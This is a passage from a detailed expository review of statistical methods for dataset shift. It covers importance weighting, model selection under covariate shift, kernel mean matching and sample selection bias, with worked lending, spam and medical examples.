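| None | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.203 | 0.375 | 100 |
| Flattened (λ = 0.56) | −0.59 | −0.003 | 0.006 | 0.759 | 58 |
| Full ratio | −0.73 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.886 | 42 |

The value 0.56 comes from the chapter, and the other figures in the table are calculated from the book's set-up. The errors exclude the noise, which no line could predict. The next two subsections explain the last column and the middle row. Weighting cuts the test error from 0.203 to 0.004. It also more than doubles the error on the training inputs, so anyone comparing the lines on held-out training data would pick the wrong one.

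Kanamori and Shimodaira check their weighted line by drawing 100 new points from the test distribution and fitting an ordinary unweighted line to them. The new line looks much like the weighted line fitted to the training data.

If the model were a cubic, both fits would approach the true curve and there would be no bias to remove. Shimodaira (2000) proved in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* that the density ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified and the sample is large, and that equal weights are best when the model is correct. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents the second result as adapting to covariate shift "for free", though the book's contributors disagree about how often real models are correctly specified.

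### What the weights cost

Weighting removes bias but adds variance, because the fit then depends mostly on a few heavily weighted points. In the cubic example, the largest possible weight is about 3.6, at x = −0.28, where training points are fairly scarce. A training point at x = 1 has a weight of about 0.01 and hardly affects the fit.

Effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of points. If n values are equally noisy, the variance of their weighted average is the noise variance times Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². Importance weights average 1, so this is roughly the noise variance times the mean squared weight, divided by n. The weighted average is then about as noisy as an unweighted average of n/(mean squared weight) values. In the example, the mean squared weight is about 2.4, so 100 weighted points have an effective sample size of about 42.

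That is acceptable for such a large reduction in bias, but the problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. If a model had ten independent inputs, each shifted in this way, the mean squared weight would be 2.39 to the tenth power, or about 6,200, so it would take about that many training points to match a single point from the test distribution.

The direction of the shift matters too. Here the test inputs are more concentrated than the training inputs, which keeps the weights bounded. If the two distributions were swapped, both densities would still be positive everywhere and the identity would still hold, but the mean squared weight would be infinite. A few extreme points could then dominate even a large sample. Gretton's lecture slides, *A Kernel Approache to Covariate Shift* (2011), give the rule of thumb that the training distribution should have heavier tails than the test distribution.

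### Flattened weights and Shimodaira's criterion

A compromise is to weight each point by the ratio raised to a power λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives every point the same weight, and λ = 1 gives the full ratio. Values in between pull the weights toward 1, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

Shimodaira's criterion is a way to choose λ without labeled test data. For a model fitted with weights w, it is

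IC_w = −2 Σᵢ [p_te(xᵢ)/p_tr(xᵢ)] log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, θ̂_w) + 2 tr(K H⁻¹).

The first term measures how badly the fitted model predicts the training data. It always uses the full ratio, whatever λ was used in the fit, because the aim is to estimate test loss. But the model was fitted to these same data, so the first term underestimates that loss, and the second term corrects for this. K is built from the gradients of the loss and H from its second derivatives, both averaged with weights. Without shift, and with a correct model, K equals H and the trace is the number of parameters. The formula then reduces to AIC, a standard criterion for comparing models. Large weights inflate K, which increases the second term.

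For the 100 points in the chapter's plot, the first term falls and the second rises as λ goes from 0 to 1, and their sum is lowest at λ = 0.56. The table's middle row gives the large-sample fit for that λ. This line is nearly as good on the test inputs as the fully weighted line, and the 100 points have an effective sample size of about 58, compared with 42 under full weighting.

Even so, 0.56 is probably too low for this problem on average. By a rough large-sample calculation, flattening reduces sampling error from about 0.004 to 0.003 but raises misfit error from 0.004 to 0.006. With only 30 training points, flattening is slightly better by the same calculation. The criterion estimates this balance from a single sample, so the λ it selects varies between datasets.

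### Cross-validation with weights

Ordinary cross-validation would be a poor way to choose λ, since it would favor the unweighted line.

The remedy is to weight the validation errors as well. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, leave out one training point at a time, fit the model to the others, and multiply the loss at the left-out point by its importance weight. Because the left-out point isn't used in the fit, the identity at the start of this section applies exactly. Averaged over possible samples, the cross-validation score therefore equals the expected test loss of a model trained on n − 1 points. The argument doesn't depend on the loss, the model or the fitting method, so it covers classification, which earlier criteria for covariate shift did not.

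They tested it on an extrapolation problem, fitting a line to 150 noisy points from a wave-shaped curve. The training inputs centered on 1 and the test inputs on 2. Over 1,000 repetitions, choosing λ by weighted cross-validation gave an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation. Using the test errors themselves to pick the best λ each time would have given 0.069. The densities were known in this experiment, but the authors report very similar results with estimated densities.

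Chapter 7, *A Conditional Expectation Approach to Model Selection and Active Learning under Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama, Rubens and Müller, 2009), describes the same method, but equations 7.37 and 7.38 omit the importance weight and so define ordinary cross-validation. Lecturers should check the formulas against the correct version in the 2007 paper before handing out the chapter.

In the chapter's own proposal, Sugiyama, Rubens and Müller treat the training inputs as fixed and average only over the noise in the outputs. They object to averaging over all possible samples because a researcher has one set of training inputs and can see where they lie. Model A may be better than model B on average over all the input sets that could have come up, and still be worse for this one.

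For squared error, the test error of a fitted function f̂ is, apart from noise, the average over test inputs of f̂² − 2f̂f + f², where f is the true function. The first term can be calculated and the last is the same for every model, so only the middle term, which contains the unknown f, has to be estimated. The importance-weighted subspace information criterion replaces f with the fully weighted fit, then corrects for the noise that affects both fits. The remaining bias is proportional to how badly the model family misses the true function, so the criterion is most accurate for good models, which are the ones that are hard to tell apart.

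The new criterion's advantage was small in practice. The chapter repeats the extrapolation problem 30,000 times with noisier data and with weights estimated from 1,000 unlabeled test inputs. With 50 training points, the average test error was 0.120 for the new criterion, 0.122 for weighted cross-validation and 0.135 for Shimodaira's criterion. With 200 points, the figures were 0.073, 0.074 and 0.075. Weighted cross-validation had only slightly higher error than the new criterion here and applies to far more models, so it is the better method to teach first.

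### Choosing which inputs to label

In active learning, the researcher chooses which inputs to label, and so creates the covariate shift. The aim is to find the training distribution that gives the lowest test error after weighting.

For large samples, Kanamori and Shimodaira show that the best training density is proportional to p_te(x)√A(x). In linear regression,

A(x) = xᵀH⁻¹x · (1 + m(x)²/σ²),

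where H is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs, m(x) is the gap between the true function and the best model in the family, and σ² is the noise variance. The formula calls for more labels where an input has more leverage on the fit and where the model fits badly. Nobody knows m(x) in advance, so the procedure has two stages. The researcher labels some inputs from the test distribution, estimates the best density from them, and draws the remaining inputs from that.

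They tried a simple version of this with 100 labels, 30 of them in the first stage. The model was a quadratic, and the true relation had a cubic term of adjustable size. When the cubic term was negligible, ordinary least squares on inputs from the test distribution did better than active learning, but active learning did better once the misfit passed a fairly low threshold.

Sugiyama, Rubens and Müller choose all the inputs before seeing any labels. The bias can't be estimated at that point, but the variance can be calculated up to a constant. Their criterion, ALICE, minimizes the variance of the weighted fit and relies on the weights to keep the bias small. They compared it with the classical approach, which minimizes the variance of the unweighted fit. Each method fitted a quadratic using 100 labels. The table gives the average test error without noise, multiplied by 1,000.

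| Method | Model correct | Very small misfit | Larger misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the test distribution | 3.11 | 3.14 | 6.01 |
| Classical design, unweighted fit | 1.31 | 2.53 | 124 |
| ALICE, weighted fit | 2.08 | 2.10 | 4.61 |

This is one of the best classroom examples in the book. When the model is correct, the classical design is clearly best, and the weights only add variance. The curves in the first two columns look identical when plotted, yet the tiny misfit in the second is enough to put ALICE ahead. In the last column the classical design fails completely, probably because widely spread inputs give a very precise fit when the quadratic model is correct, but distant points worsen the fit near the test inputs when it is wrong. The weights limit the influence of those points.

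Choosing which inputs to label is also difficult because the best inputs depend on the model, and choosing a model requires labeled data. If a researcher alternates between choosing inputs and choosing a model, the early inputs may suit a model that is later dropped. If the researcher picks a model at random and chooses all the inputs for it, the final model may be different. The chapter proposes choosing inputs that work well on average across the candidate models. With 100 labels, this gave an error of 5.12 (again multiplied by 1,000), compared with 5.57 for alternating, 5.65 for starting from a random model and 5.92 for inputs from the test distribution. With 250 labels, starting from a random model gave a higher error than not using active learning (3.91 against 3.78).

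### Weights by matching averages

So far the densities have mostly been given. In practice there are only two samples, labeled training data and unlabeled test inputs. One could estimate both densities and divide, but this is fragile. Where the training density is close to zero, a small error in estimating it produces a huge weight. It also solves a harder problem than necessary, since only the ratio matters and only at the training points. (Ben-David, in chapter 5, doubts that a finite sample can give a reliable ratio without further assumptions.)

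In chapter 8, *Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Matching*, Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) choose the weights directly so that the weighted training data resemble the test data. In the email example, 40% of the training emails and 70% of the test emails have a link. If all training emails with a link get one weight, all others get another, and the weights average 1, the weighted share with a link reaches 70% only when the weights are 1.75 for emails with a link and 0.5 for the others. These are the exact importance weights, calculated without using a density.

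With numerical inputs, matching the average of x isn't enough, since two distributions can have the same mean and different spreads. One could also match the averages of x², x³ and so on. A kernel does this implicitly. It is a function k(x, x′) that scores how similar two inputs are, and it corresponds to a long, often infinite, list of features Φ(x). For the kernels called universal, two distributions have the same average features only if they are identical. Kernel mean matching finds weights βᵢ that minimize

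‖ (1/n_tr) Σᵢ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_te) Σⱼ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |(1/n_tr) Σᵢ βᵢ − 1| ≤ ε,

where the xᵢ are training inputs and the x′ⱼ are test inputs. Multiplying out the square leaves only kernel values, and the problem becomes minimizing ½βᵀKβ − κᵀβ, a quadratic program that standard software can solve. K holds the similarities between training points. κᵢ is large when training point i is close to many test points, which pushes its weight up. The K term pushes weights down where training points crowd together, since a few of them can then represent the region.

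The bound B limits the influence of any one point. The tolerance ε is needed because even the true weights don't average exactly 1 in a finite sample. In their experiments, Gretton and colleagues set B to 1,000, which no weight reached, and ε to (√n − 1)/√n. With 100 training points, ε is 0.9, so the average weight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. These constraints were very loose, so the matching mostly determined the weights.

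With unlimited data and a universal kernel, the solution is exactly the density ratio. For finite samples, the authors say they don't guarantee weights close to the true ones, but they show that this may not matter. If the expected loss, as a function of x, is smooth enough to be a linear combination of the kernel's features, then matching the average features also matches the average loss. The remaining error depends on how closely the averages match and on the effective sample size, which they define as n_tr²/Σβᵢ².

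They also rerun the cubic example 100 times, with 100 training and 100 test inputs each time. Kernel mean matching had a lower test error than weights from the true density ratio, and also beat Shimodaira's criterion. The estimated weights probably beat the true ones because matching also corrects for chance differences between the particular samples, while the true ratio corrects only for the difference between the two distributions.

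The weak point of kernel mean matching is the choice of kernel width, which sets how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Weighted cross-validation can't choose the width, because it needs the weights first. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) give this as a reason for a different method in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. They write the weight as a function of the input, using a sum of bell-shaped bumps centered on test inputs with nonnegative heights. They then choose the heights to make the average log weight at the test inputs as large as possible, while keeping the average weight at the training inputs equal to 1. Because the function gives a weight at any input, they can hold back some test inputs and choose the width that gives the highest average log weight there. This requires no labels. Kernel mean matching in its original form gives weights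 only at the training points, so it can't be evaluated on held-out inputs. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions*, Bickel (2009) found a way to extend it to new inputs and tune it by cross-validation.

### Weights from a classifier

Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) also avoid densities in chapter 9, *Discriminative Learning under Covariate Shift with a Single Optimization Problem*. They pool the training and test inputs and ask how likely it is that a given input came from the training set. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a weight:

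p_te(x)/p_tr(x) = [P(train)/P(test)] × [1/P(train|x) − 1].

In the email example, the pool contains 1,100 emails with a link, 400 of them from training, so P(train|link) is 4/11. Because the training and test sets are the same size, the weight for these emails is 1/P(train|link) − 1 = 11/4 − 1 = 1.75. For emails without a link, the weight is 900/600 − 1 = 0.5. Estimating one probability for a yes-or-no question is usually much easier than estimating two densities over thousands of words.

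If the classifier is a logistic regression with coefficients v, the weight is proportional to exp(−v·x). This form is correct only if the logarithm of the true weight is linear in x. In the cubic example, that logarithm contains a term in x², so a logistic regression on x alone would give the wrong weights. Adding x² as a feature could correct them.

The obvious procedure has two stages: fit v, then train the final classifier with the resulting weights. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer combine them. With θ for the coefficients of the final classifier, they minimize

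Σ_train c·exp(−v·xᵢ) ℓ(yᵢ θ·xᵢ) + Σ_all log(1 + exp(−σᵢ v·xᵢ)) + ‖θ‖²/2s_θ² + ‖v‖²/2s_v²

over v and θ together. Here c is the ratio of training to test set size, and σᵢ is 1 for training inputs and −1 for test inputs. The first sum is the weighted loss of the final classifier. The second is the loss of the classifier that separates training from test inputs, and the last two terms keep the coefficients small.

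They argue for a joint solution on statistical grounds. Finding the most probable v first and then the best θ for it generally doesn't give the most probable pair (v, θ) given all the data, so the two-stage procedure adds an approximation. The formula also suggests an argument against the joint solution, because the first sum gets smaller if v changes so that badly predicted training examples receive less weight. The joint solution can therefore give an example less weight because it is hard to classify, even if it is typical of the test data. Only the second sum counteracts this.

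The optimization problem is provably convex if the loss ℓ is exponential, so it has no false local optima. With the more common logistic loss, the problem isn't convex, and the search can get stuck in a false local optimum.

### Results on real data

Gretton and colleagues first studied a dataset of 699 benign and malignant breast tumors, from which they selected training cases in a biased way. Their classifier was a support vector machine, whose parameter C controls how closely it follows the training data. With a small C, which makes the decision boundary very smooth, weighting by kernel mean matching greatly reduced the error, in some cases from an extremely high level to close to the error at the best C. With C at 1 or 10, where the classifier worked well without weighting, weighting had no consistent effect and often made the results slightly worse.

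They then run 18 comparisons on public datasets, choosing the model's parameters by ordinary cross-validation. They bias the training data deliberately, so they know the true selection probabilities and can also test weights computed from those. They report that kernel mean matching improved the results in five comparisons, worsened them in four and made little difference in nine. The true weights helped in six and hurt in three, though the text lists one dataset, Delta Ailerons with selection by output, in both groups. In their results table, the true weights cut the error on that dataset from 0.64 to 0.405. The next table gives some of the extremes, along with a medical example discussed below.

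| Data | Unweighted | True weights | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 or 9, selected by input | 0.15 | 0.056 | 0.08 |
| Computer activity (cpu-small) | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Bank8FM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.068 |
| California housing | 0.694 | 0.684 | 0.728 |
| Haberman, selected by input | 0.266 | 0.318 | 0.33 |
| Puma8nh | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Prostate tumors, selected by label | 0.40 | 0.091 | 0.083 |

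(The rows for digits, Haberman and prostate tumors give error rates. The others give squared error divided by the variance of the output.)

The cases where the true weights fail are the most informative, because errors in estimating the weights can't explain them. On the Haberman data, the true weights raised the error from 27% to 32%. As in the cubic example, cross-validation had probably already found a model flexible enough to have little bias, so the weights only added variance.

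These results are less favorable than those in the method's first paper, where kernel mean matching always improved performance. Gretton and colleagues explain that the earlier experiments used wide kernels, which made the fitted functions too simple and left a lot of bias to correct. They deserve credit for rerunning the comparison with properly tuned models and publishing the weaker results. Gretton's conclusions in his 2011 slides are much the same. He reports large gains for simple learning methods and mixed results for powerful ones, and says model selection is still an open issue.

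Some datasets are too small for anything but a simple model. The prostate data contain only 102 tissue samples, with 12,600 gene measurements each, so the researchers used a linear classifier. They made normal tissue much more likely than tumor tissue to enter the training data. Kernel mean matching cut the error from 40% to 8.3%, even though selection by label violates the covariate shift assumption. They also trained on one laboratory's data and tested on another's, without adding any bias. For two breast cancer datasets, weighting reduced the error from 8.6% to 5.2% in one direction and left it at 6.1% in the other. For two prostate datasets, it reduced the error from 26% to 17% in one direction but raised it from 3% to 9% in the other.

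Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer use only data in which the training and test sets differ naturally. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 − AUC is the rate of ranking errors. In the first experiment, they train a spam filter on 1,000 emails from various sources and apply it to nine people's inboxes. The unweighted filter had an average AUC of 0.994. Using about a thousand unlabeled emails from the user's inbox, the joint method with exponential loss removed 30% of the remaining ranking errors. The two-stage version and kernel mean matching did about as well, while weights from separately estimated densities did no better than the unweighted filter.

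The second experiment trained classifiers on papers from before 1996 to tell machine learning papers from networking papers, then tested them on later papers. The baseline AUC was 0.998, and the joint methods removed about 15% of the remaining ranking errors. Kernel mean matching did so much worse than the unweighted classifier that it was left out of the plot.

The third experiment uses radar data from 29 minefields, training on one field and testing on another for nearly all of the 812 possible pairs. Kernel mean matching and the joint method with exponential loss did best, and both beat the unweighted classifier by a statistically significant margin. But the gain was only a few thousandths on an average AUC of 0.64, which is still too low for a detector to be of much use in a minefield.

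Solving for the weights and the classifier together made little difference overall. It helped slightly on the computer science papers when there were many test inputs, and the version with exponential loss helped on the minefield data, but there was no clear benefit on spam. Bickel's thesis says the two-stage version performs comparably. The two-stage version is also easier to use, because its second stage can be almost any standard learning method that accepts weighted examples.

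## Sample selection bias: when the label affects who is in the data

A bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay, but it learns the outcome only for applicants it approved. Even careful records therefore cover only a filtered part of the population. *Binary classification under sample selection bias* (Hein, 2008), which became chapter 3 of the book, uses this example and an income survey that richer people tend not to answer.

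The weights in the previous section correct only for differences between approved and rejected applicants that appear in the bank's records. Suppose loan officers interview each applicant and form an impression that they never write down. If the impression helps predict repayment, then among applicants with identical records, those who would repay are more likely to get a loan. Selection then depends on the label even when we hold the recorded inputs fixed, although the officers don't know who will repay. Storkey defines this bias with his variable v.

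### Four kinds of selection

Hein writes s = 1 if a case enters the training data. The label is + for applicants who would repay and − for those who would default. The training distribution is p(x, y|s=1), and the test distribution is p(x, y), which covers the whole population. What matters is p(s=1|x, y), the chance that a case with inputs x and label y enters. There are four possibilities:

- Under random selection, this chance is the same for every case, and there is no shift.
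- If it depends only on x, the result is covariate shift. A bank is in this position if it approves loans by a fixed formula that uses only the recorded inputs. Statisticians say that the labels are "missing at random."
- If it depends only on y, the result is prior probability shift. This would happen if a bank passed most defaulted loans to a debt collector and deleted the files.
- In the general case it depends on both, as with the interviews.

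Selection on the class alone is easy to correct if the selection rates are known. Storkey reweights the output probabilities and Hein moves the decision threshold, but both methods lead to the same decisions. If 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters enter the training data, the bank should predict repayment only when the learned probability of repayment is above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

Selection can only remove cases, which limits the shifts it can produce. If some combination of input and label is k times as common in training as in the population, at most 1/k of the population can be in the training data. In the email table of the first section, emails without a link are twice as common in the old mail as in the new, so the old mail could be a selection of up to half the new mail, containing every email without a link and two sevenths of the others. For selection to produce a shift, p_tr(x,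 y)/p_te(x, y) must have a finite upper limit. The covariate shift in the cubic example from chapter 6 fails this condition because its training inputs spread more widely than its test inputs, so dropping test cases could not produce it.

Economists studied selection bias long before machine learning researchers did. Wages are a standard example, since data on them exist only for people who chose to work, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2000* (2000) when it honored James Heckman. In *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979), Heckman treats the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression. His model has one equation for the outcome and one for selection, and the unexplained parts of the two may be correlated. If both parts are normally distributed, the average unexplained part of the outcome among selected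 people is proportional to λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ is the normal density and Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, is the person's chance of selection. λ is 0.29 for someone with an 84% chance of working and 1.53 for someone with a 16% chance. A person who works despite a low chance of doing so probably has some unrecorded reason, such as an unusually good offer. To correct the bias, the analyst estimates everyone's chance of selection, computes λ, and adds it to the wage regression. But the formula for λ assumes normality, which nobody can check for people whose wages are missing. Hein doubts that such assumptions often hold in real data, and asks how much one can conclude without them.

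### The selection index

For cases with inputs x, let r₊ be the chance that a repayer enters the training data and r₋ the chance that a defaulter does. Hein measures the bias by the selection index:

s(x) = (r₊ − r₋) / (r₊ + r₋).

The index is 0 when both labels are equally likely to enter. It approaches 1 when almost only repayers enter and −1 when almost only defaulters do. (Hein uses the letter s for both the index and the selection variable, so a lecturer may want to rename one of them.)

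Hein also rescales the probability of repayment to run from −1 to 1. The training regression function is η_tr(x) = 2p(+|x, s=1) − 1, and the test regression function is η_te(x) = 2p(+|x) − 1. A positive value means that repayment is more likely than default, so the Bayes classifier only needs the sign. Theorem 3.3 converts one function into the other:

η_te(x) = [η_tr(x) − s(x)] / [1 − s(x) η_tr(x)].

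Suppose the bank approves repayers with probability 0.8 and defaulters with probability 0.2 among applicants with a certain record. Then s(x) = 0.6. If 75% of the approved applicants repaid, η_tr is 0.5 and η_te is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.3) ≈ −0.14, a repayment rate of about 43%. A classifier trained on the bank's data would predict repayment for applicants with this record, even though most of them would default.

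One can check this by counting. Of 700 such applicants, 300 would repay and 400 would default. The bank approves 240 of the 300 and 80 of the 400, so 240 of the 320 approved applicants, or 75%, would repay. Because the approval rates are 0.8 and 0.2, selection multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds among approved applicants are 3 to 1, and dividing by 4 gives the population odds of 3 to 4. Hein's formula is this division, written on a scale from −1 to 1.

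The two Bayes classifiers agree at x if and only if

|η_tr(x)| ≥ sign(η_tr(x)) s(x).

If selection favors the label that is rarer in the training data, the right-hand side is negative and the prediction can't flip. In the example, approval favors repayers, so if most approved applicants with some record defaulted, an even larger share of all applicants with that record would default. If selection favors the more common label, the prediction still can't flip when the majority is large enough. With an index of 0.6, η_tr has to be at least 0.6, which corresponds to a repayment rate of 80%, so only predictions for records with training repayment rates between 50% and 80% could flip. Under covariate shift the index is zero everywhere, so no prediction flips.

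The theorem requires examples with either label to have some chance of entering the data. If the officers could spot and reject every future defaulter among applicants with a certain record, all the approved applicants with that record would repay, and we could learn nothing from that 100% repayment rate about the ones who were rejected.

Few banks would lend at a 51% chance of repayment, but the odds calculation works for any threshold. A bank that wants a 90% chance needs odds of 9 to 1 in the population. Under the same selection, those odds correspond to 36 to 1 among approved applicants, or about a 97% chance.

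Hein also works out how much error a flip adds. In the example, predicting repayment is wrong for 57% of applicants and predicting default is wrong for 43%, so the flip adds 14 percentage points of error, which is |η_te|. If the index never exceeds δ in size, the extra error over the whole population is at most δ times the share of cases with |η_tr| below δ. Suppose cases with one label are at most 22% more likely to enter the data than cases with the other, so δ is 0.1, and a tenth of applicants have training repayment rates between 45% and 55%. The extra error is then at most one percentage point. Mild selection bias therefore adds little error to the best possible classifier, even though it makes the probabilities wrong everywhere.

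### What the rejected applications can settle

The bank can't determine the index from the training data alone. But it also has the rejected applications, without outcomes, so it knows a = p(s=1|x), the share of applicants with inputs x that it approved. Let q be the repayment rate among those it approved. The repayment rate among those it rejected could be anything from 0 to 1, so the rate for everyone with inputs x lies between aq and aq + (1 − a). Hein credits the economist Charles Manski with pioneering this approach, called partial identification.

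The bank can be sure that most such applicants would repay if aq is at least one half, or q ≥ 1/(2a). Since η_tr = 2q − 1, this is the same as η_tr ≥ (1 − a)/a. The argument for default is the same with the labels exchanged, which gives the usable part of lemma 3.6: the two Bayes classifiers agree wherever

|η_tr(x)| ≥ (1 − a)/a.

Because |η_tr| can't exceed 1, this is impossible if a is below one half. At exactly one half, it requires every approved applicant to have the same label. The bound is therefore informative only where the bank approved more than half of the applicants.

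| Share approved | Repayment rate needed among the approved | Range for all applicants if 75% of the approved repaid |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 67.5% to 77.5% |
| 70% | 71% | 52.5% to 82.5% |
| 60% | 83% | 45% to 85% |
| 50% | 100% | 37.5% to 87.5% |
| 40% | Impossible | 30% to 90% |

In the worked example, the bank approved 320 of 700 applicants (46%), so we can't tell from the rejected applications whether the flip occurred.

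The chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* states that the bound is informative only if p(s=1|x) < 1/2, "or equivalently" if p(x) < 2p(x|s=1)p(s=1). By Bayes' rule, the second condition means p(s=1|x) > 1/2, so the first inequality appears to be reversed in the printed text.

The first line of the lemma has a similar problem. It reads sign(η_tr(x)) s(x) ≥ (1 − a)/a, although Hein then explains that he needs an upper bound. If a bank approves 80% of applicants at random, the index is 0, but the printed line would require at least 0.25. Changing ≥ to ≤ isn't enough. If 70 of 100 applicants would repay, and the bank approves all 70 and 10 of the others, the index is 0.5, which is above 0.25. The corrected line holds only where the more common label in training is not the more common one in the population, but a flip can occur only in those cases. Hein's own manuscript has the same inequalities,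 so the errors did not come from typesetting.

Even a correct bound requires knowing how many people were left out of the sample. The organizers of a medical trial may know who took part and what the general population looks like, but not how many people refused. Without that number, they can't calculate *a*, even with unlabeled data from the population.

The bound also seems to conflict with reweighting, because importance weights are largest where a is smallest, which is where the labels are least trustworthy. Hein calls this an "apparent contradiction" and leaves it for future work. It seems to come from different assumptions about the selection. If the bank used only the recorded inputs, the few labels from rarely approved groups are sound and should count for more. But if the officers also relied on their impressions, those labels may be the most misleading in the data. The bank can't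 tell from the data which is true, so it has to find out how its officers made their decisions.

### Discarding labels that may mislead

In chapter 3, Hein gives a checkerboard example of pure covariate shift and also tests a method that drops untrustworthy labels. The method assumes that two inputs probably have the same label if a path through dense regions of the test data connects them. It links every point, labeled or not, to its nearest neighbors. It then gives each point a score, with one penalty for disagreeing with the training labels and another for differing from the scores of linked points. In the adaptive version, Hein removes the links between training points, so that labels spread only through the test data, and adjusts the second penalty to follow the test density.

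Hein compares three ways of treating the training labels. The standard method counts them all equally, the second gives them importance weights, and the third also drops those where |f̂(x)| < c(1 − a)/a. Here f̂ is a classifier fitted to the training data alone, and c is a constant. Hein uses the largest c that keeps at least half the labels of each class, rather than the c = 1 that would apply the lemma exactly, so the lemma's guarantee no longer applies.

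The population has two equally common classes, which form round Gaussian clouds centered at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) with standard deviation 0.6. The best possible rule is a vertical line halfway between them, which is wrong about 4.8% of the time. Each run has 1,000 points in all, and Hein repeats each experiment 20 times. The first of his three selection schemes is random. The second depends only on the inputs and rarely picks points near the boundary. The third biases both the inputs and the labels. Near the origin, its training labels partly follow a different pattern, with one class toward the upper right and the other toward the lower left.

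The table shows the average error, in percent, of the standard method and the adaptive version of discarding. The unlabeled data are either a separate sample from the population or the cases left over after selection, like the bank's rejected applicants.

| Selection | Unlabeled data | Standard | Discarding | Standard, best settings | Discarding, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Separate sample | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
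| Random | Leftover cases | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Inputs only | Separate sample | 5.3 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Inputs only | Leftover cases | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| General | Separate sample | 7.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| General | Leftover cases | 9.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The "Standard" and "Discarding" columns use the number of neighbors and smoothing strength selected by cross-validation on the training data. The last two columns use the settings with the lowest test error, which nobody could know in practice.

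Under the first two schemes, discarding up to half the labels raised the error by at most 0.3 percentage points. Under general selection bias, discarding labels reduced the error from 7.3% to 5.3% with a separate sample and from 9.0% to 6.0% with the leftover cases. Importance weights alone did not help: the error was at least 7.4% in the first case and 9.1% in the second.

With the best settings, the standard method and Hein's method, which discards some labels, perform nearly equally well even under general selection bias. The standard method could find a good classifier, but cross-validation picked a worse one because the held-out labels had the same bias as the other labels. Discarding labels probably helps mainly by improving this choice, since Hein's cross-validation also ignores the discarded labels.

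A toy dataset is good for showing this kind of failure because Hein knows the true distribution and controls the selection, but it can't show how often the method would help on real data. The two clouds suit the method's main assumption, and the misleading labels are concentrated near the origin, where selection is rare and the rule is most likely to drop labels.

The third scheme also breaks the chapter's condition that selection can only remove cases. By Hein's formulas, the rarer class makes up about 0.4% of the population at (−1, 1) but 22% of the training labels there. The scheme selects at least 10% of the cases at that point, so the selected cases of the rarer class would be more than 2% of all cases there, over five times as many as exist. Hein has in effect relabeled some of the training cases, so the experiment is closer to a test with wrong labels than to the bank's problem.

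### A lender that approved some loans at random

This problem is now often called "selective labels." *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which is about predicting heart attacks, links it to what medical researchers have long called verification bias, where doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, and those patients aren't typical. Lending is still a standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants in general.

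The size of the bias is hard to measure because lenders rarely lend to people they expect to default. But in Spain, the financial technology company Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses these loans as a test set. Of the 39,579 borrowers approved in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 66% of those approved at random. By the odds calculation above, good borrowers were about three times as likely as bad ones to be approved in the usual way, for an overall index of about 0.5. But Monedo's usual process was fully automated, so most of the difference may come from the recorded inputs. The index at any particular input would then be close to zero, and the shift would be mainly covariate shift.

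Correcting the training data helped only a little. A model trained only on approved borrowers had an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample, compared with 0.803 for the best Heckman-type model, 0.804 for importance weights, and 0.817 for the researchers' own method. Their method adds some rejected applicants to the training data with guessed labels. It first removes applicants who are very unlike the approved borrowers or almost the same as them, then keeps only those whose labels it can guess confidently. The filter contributed the most to the gain. In simulations, Heckman's approach did better than theirs once hidden information overrode more than 20% of the automated decisions, so the ranking might differ at a bank with influential loan officers.

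Fixing the evaluation helped more. When Kozodoi and colleagues estimated a model's AUC from approved borrowers alone, the estimate was typically off by 0.123, and importance weighting did no better, at 0.128. They reduced the error to 0.011 by including the rejected applicants. They drew a random outcome for each one, using the default probability from an earlier scoring model, then calculated the AUC for everyone and averaged it over many repetitions. The method depends on the earlier scores, but in simulations even badly distorted scores gave better estimates than leaving the rejected applicants out.

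In the journal version (2025), Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training raises the return per dollar lent by up to 2.07 percentage points, and better evaluation by up to 5.76. The profit calculation uses assumed loan sizes and interest rates, so the finding that evaluation adds more than training is more reliable than the amounts. That finding agrees with Hein's toy experiment, where choosing between models was also the main difficulty.

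Without a random sample, one can sometimes use differences among the people who make the decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, study bail in New York City, where courts learn whether a defendant misbehaves before trial only if a judge releases the defendant. Judges release different shares of defendants, and cases are assigned to them almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, and 20% of those released misbehave. By the reasoning behind lemma 3.6, between 18% and 28% of all that judge's defendants would misbehave if released. Because the assignment is nearly random, the same range applies approximately to the other judges' defendants, including those whom strict judges detained.

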